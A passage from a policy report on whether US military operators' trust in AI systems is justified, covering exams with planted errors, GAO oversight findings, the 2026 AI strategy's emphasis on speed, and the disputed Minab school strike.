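| Usually catches 90% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs | About 18 | About 4 | About 94% |

Both limits are necessary because soldiers could otherwise pass by rejecting everything or accepting everything. The right limits depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

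About 6 percent of the good soldiers would fail by bad luck, so the department would probably want to allow a second attempt with new cases. This would raise the weaker soldiers' chance of passing at least once from about 5 percent to about 10 percent, which might be acceptable for a detector used to point cameras, but not for one used to aim missiles.

The exam also needs errors that soldiers haven't seen in training. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for training with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues warn that adding the 2003 incidents to the scenarios is not enough, because a rehearsed anomaly becomes routine and different ones will occur in the next war. If trainees practiced on trucks in shadow and under nets, the examiners might test them on trucks in dust or with a faulty camera. The examiners would also have to reproduce the pace of real work,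 since an operator who catches every error in an hour of quiet study may miss most of them at the end of a night shift.

Soldiers may become unusually suspicious if one output in five is wrong, but instructors could avoid this by hiding the errors in weeks of ordinary simulator practice. Instructors should also tell soldiers afterwards which outputs were wrong and why, because Hawley and colleagues consider practice with expert feedback essential to acquiring a skill. Soldiers would need to retake the exam periodically and whenever a new version of the detector fails in different ways.

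A similar exam would work for some uses of generative AI. Examiners could remove a deployment from a sergeant's promotion package and see whether anyone checks it against the original record, or insert a false claim into an intelligence summary. They would need less technical knowledge of the model than they would of a detector, since they could plant the errors themselves. But the planted errors should be based on ones the model really makes, or users will learn to catch the wrong ones.

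Training to any standard can turn into another rote drill. Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee can meet the standard for every individual task and still be "clueless" about how to fight the air battle. For a job this complex, the cases would have to be parts of a whole scenario in which the crew must also talk to headquarters, track friendly aircraft and decide when to stop the system. That would be much more expensive than showing soldiers 100 images, and scoring would depend more on the instructors' judgment.

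The department could also use the exam to test the causal claim in the second tenet. It could give the exam to half of a group of soldiers before the usual course and to the other half after it. If the soldiers tested after the course caught more errors without rejecting many more correct outputs, the course would have at least part of the effect the tenet assumes. If they only accepted more outputs, both correct and incorrect, the course would have increased their confidence without justifying it.

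A third possible result is that even well-trained soldiers keep missing the errors. After working with Patriot for 35 years, Hawley came to suspect something like this about it, concluding that reliably supervising a complex automated system is in many respects too much to expect of people. In that case, more training would be the wrong remedy, and the department would have to redesign the system or stop relying on operators to catch its mistakes.

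## What has been carried out, and what the 2026 strategy changed

Whether the department retrains operators or redesigns their systems, someone has to set the standards and follow up on the results, and few people are available to do this. As of February 2026, CDAO had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). With 378 reported uses of AI across the department, that is one person for every 126 uses. CDAO officials told GAO that the real number was probably higher and that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while restructuring the division, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

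According to CDAO's records, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after Hicks signed it. CDAO presumably considers the other 35, or 55 percent, done. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the work is finished, because the count gives every task the same weight. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks finished was for each part of the department to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead. An office can designate a lead with one memo, while a test range takes years to build.

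The total also doesn't show how many of the 29 belong to the second tenet, Warfighter Trust, so they could include all eight of its testing and training tasks described earlier, or none. The department's publications suggest that it has written most of the testing guidance but may not have finished the metrics library or the test range.

### A council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the different parts of the department coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Oliverio reported that CDAO officials told GAO the division had been too busy with other priorities, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components (military services, agencies and similar bodies) said they ran into problems during the gap that the council could have helped with. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about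 the review, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway, and the Air Force found it hard to get information on other components' practices while building its own oversight.

This matters for operators because one unit can learn from another's failures. If the Navy discovers that a model misses small boats at dusk, an Army unit using a related model to find trucks has a reason to test it at dusk too. Units can share such findings without a council, but if they have no regular forum, sharing depends on personal contacts. The council has met again since August 2025, but it still has no charter setting its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

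GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI, though it cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, and four had not identified its operational risks. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, so operators of those systems can't count on a warning when test results no longer apply. Bot Mutiny reported that the Marine Corps respondent also said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks. Much targeting work takes place on such networks, so the tools may be missing where mistakes do the most harm.

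GAO recommended that CDAO issue a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including those on the AI workforce. The department agreed with both new recommendations in an email, and both remain open with no completion date. Its agreement on staffing appears to conflict with what CDAO officials had told GAO about the vacancies.

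### Late policy and a new chain of command

The department's inspector general had found similar delays two years earlier. In February 2022, Hicks ordered a directive setting out CDAO's authority, with a deadline of 1 June, the month the department published the Pathway. The directive was still a draft in June 2024, according to the inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024) governance of AI. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged into CDAO, and the drafts cancelled or absorbed only six. CDAO and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was responsible for it.

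The inspector general recommended that CDAO publish a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI adoption strategy and define key terms in it. John Turner, CDAO's acting policy chief, replied in September 2024, more than two years after the Pathway, that the definitions belonged in a formal policy instruction, which CDAO was still drafting. The inspector general did not list the terms, so it is unclear whether they included "justified confidence".

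Turner disputed part of the criticism, arguing that CDAO was already following guidance it had emailed out. This is a fair point, since people can do good work under a draft. The inspector general examined policy documents and interviewed officials but did not test any AI systems, so the findings don't show that any particular system was unsafe. The department has since issued the directive, which GAO cites as a source of CDAO's authority.

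On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said the aim was to deliver AI faster and to connect research more closely with its use. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, objected that the force would take such a move to mean that AI isn't a priority. Supporters answered that the move would take AI from the laboratory to the battlefield more effectively.

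The move could help or hurt operators' confidence. The research and engineering office sponsors CaTE, the center set up to measure calibrated trust, so the people studying trust and the people writing test guidance now answer to the same official. But since January 2026 that official has also been in charge of removing barriers to fielding AI. If CDAO's testers find that soldiers rely too heavily on a popular tool, they have to report this to the official responsible for speeding up its use.

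### What finished tasks would show

The Pathway's own measures of progress, in lines of effort 1.1.3 and 1.1.4, are how far the department has adopted Responsible AI practices and how many tasks it has completed. The department can easily report both without examining any operators.

The department could finish all 64 tasks and satisfy both of the Pathway's measures while operators still trust a system too much. Suppose a unit receives the truck detector that is right 95 percent of the time in open desert and 55 percent in towns. Testers have found this difference using the new framework, the vendor has supplied a manual, and the operators have completed the course and know how to switch the detector off. A system for reporting complaints is in place, and the unit's Responsible AI lead has filed every report on time. But the course gave the operators only the average accuracy of 75 percent,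 so when the unit moves into a town, they trust the detector as much as before and are wrong nearly half the time.

The finished tasks would make the problem easier to find, because testers would have the metrics and a monitoring system could supply the data. But someone would still have to compare the operators' confidence with the detector's record in towns.

Tracking the use of a practice can still be useful when there is evidence that the practice works. A health ministry that counts how many hospitals have adopted handwashing learns something about patient safety, because researchers have shown that handwashing prevents infections. The department would need similar evidence that its practices make operators' confidence more accurate. Without it, a project team that completes CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit, a voluntary process for checking projects against the ethical principles, has shown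 only that it used the toolkit.

The count can also make confidence seem less justified than it is. A unit whose sergeants record every false detection and discuss the pattern each week might have well-justified confidence even with 29 tasks unfinished.

### Responsible AI in the January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth. Its paragraph on "Responsible AI" sets two conditions for the models the department uses. They must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and they must be free of vendors' usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models. Contracts for AI services were to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

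| | The Pathway (2022) | The strategy (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible AI | Putting the five ethical principles into practice | Objective models, with no vendor limits on lawful military use |
| Aim for operators | Justified confidence | Access to the newest models |
| Measures | Adoption of practices and completion of tasks | Speed of deployment, operational cycle time, usage and mission impact |
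| Testing | A way to earn trust | An item in a passage about removing "blockers" |

Objectivity is relevant to trust, since a model that answers truthfully deserves more of it. But a good score on a benchmark for ideological bias is little evidence that a model will get the range of an enemy missile right. Usage policies have even less to do with accuracy, except when a vendor forbids a use because its model is too unreliable for it. A contract that removes such a restriction could also remove a useful warning. Vendors also restrict uses for moral and commercial reasons, so the department can't treat every restriction as evidence of a technical weakness.

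The passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. Taken literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, for example by giving testers quicker access to data. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles. The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The Pathway and the operational testing manual are department policy, so the board could presumably waive much of what they require, unless a law also requires it.

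In the memorandum, Hegseth didn't repeal the Pathway or mention it, the ethical principles, trust or confidence. But he ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance, presumably including the Pathway, into line with the new strategy. CDAO was still tracking the 64 tasks three months later, and in October the department accepted GAO's recommendations for continuing the work. Justified confidence therefore seems to remain official policy, but officials have a reason to give it less weight when it conflicts with speed, because Hegseth told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

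The new measures will probably have more influence than the old ones, because the department is to base future funding decisions mainly on usage and mission impact. A team might review 1,000 detections a day, of which 800 are correct. At first the operators spend a minute on each, and accept 780 of the correct detections and 20 of the wrong ones. Later they spend ten seconds on each and accept everything. The team now looks better on speed and usage, because review time has fallen by five-sixths and the number of detections it acts on has risen from 800 to 1,000. But it also acts on 200 false detections a day, up from 20.

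A measure of mission impact could show this if it counted wrong targets as well as targets struck, but the memorandum leaves that choice to CDAO. On its website, CDAO reports that GenAI.mil had reached a million users and nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 per user. These figures don't show whether users got good answers or had to repeat questions because the answers were wrong.

On the same page, CDAO still names trust as one of the three parts of its approach, along with speed and focus, and writes that "technology is useless without trust". It aims for an advantage built on the "full confidence" of soldiers and allies. That is a worse goal than the Pathway's, because full confidence is justified only in a system that never fails.

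### The argument over speed

The department's case for speed is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. AI models are improving so quickly that a year of testing may leave soldiers with a much worse model than the one an enemy can buy. While they wait for AI, soldiers also keep making their own mistakes, as the human planners did in the Air Force's experiment.

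Hegseth also wanted to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and improve the systems continuously. This could improve calibration, because operators who use a tool in the field will meet conditions that no tester thought of. They can learn when it fails if someone tells them which outputs were wrong. The memorandum calls for gathering feedback from operators but doesn't mention giving them any.

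Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the department needed to remove many of its old barriers, but argue that it hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now fields so quickly. In May 2026, for example, it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure or staff. They also note that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status. CDAO lists some progress, including a drone project with Special Operations Command that went from development to use by trained operators in 90 days. However, it gives no figures on how well the operators judged the drones.

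Kane and Chaudhry mainly criticize the rule that the newest models should be ready for deployment within 30 days of public release. They argue that it defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then work around it. They also warn that fluent, precise recommendations will make operators defer too much. Both could happen, because operators will probably distrust a model that makes obvious mistakes and trust it too much if its mistakes are hard to see. Too much trust is more dangerous, because operators have no reason to work around a tool that seems to be working.

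As evidence of unreliability, Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made things up in 27 to 85 percent of short factual answers. The models the department can buy now are much better. Hegseth could argue from this that slow evaluations describe models nobody uses anymore, and Kane and Chaudhry could reply that the department therefore needs to evaluate models faster.

Frequent updates also leave operators little time to learn how a model fails. An analyst who checks 200 outputs a month from a model that is wrong 3 percent of the time will see about six errors if they catch them all. That is rarely enough to reveal a pattern, such as a tendency to confuse units with similar names. If the vendor replaces the model the next month, the analyst has to start again, perhaps with a better model that fails in different ways. Analysts could learn much more by pooling the errors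 they find, but somebody would have to collect and compare them.

The 30-day rule requires CDAO to make rapid deployment possible, but it doesn't force every unit to use a new model for every task. A commander could presumably let staff draft memos with the new model at once while keeping the old one for intelligence summaries until testers had compared the two. That way, the department could move quickly and still protect justified confidence. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also rejects the idea of a trade-off, telling Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as operationally effective AI. This is true of a system's effect over a whole campaign, but a program manager with a deadline this month may still have to choose between testing and delivering on time.

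### The school in Minab

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed how much can depend on such choices. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each.

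One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The department had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause remains in dispute.

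The deaths alone don't show whether the planners' confidence was justified. If commanders had been 99 percent sure of each of the campaign's 13,000 targets, and perfectly calibrated, about 130 would still have been wrong. That would not excuse the strike, because a 1 percent chance of error may be far too high when the building could be a school. But investigators have to look at what the planners knew beforehand as well as the result.

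Investigators would first need system logs showing whether AI had proposed or ranked this target, what data it used and how old the data were. If an intelligence database still listed the building as a military site and the software repeated the entry correctly, the planners could have been right to trust the software but wrong to trust the database. Investigators would also need to know what the screen showed about the age and certainty of the information, how long each person spent checking it, and whether anyone acted under orders that discouraged checking. The reported warnings are especially important, because if the people who approved the strike had received a specific warning about the site and did nothing to resolve it, their confidence was not justified, however reliable the software generally was.

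The most useful evidence would be the record of similar targets from before the strike. Suppose analysts had checked 200 targets based on equally old intelligence and found that 20 were no longer military sites. A planner who knew this, and had no newer information, should have been about 90 percent sure that the next target was still a military site. Without such a record, the planners would have had no good grounds for high confidence in a target of this kind until someone had checked it against recent images.
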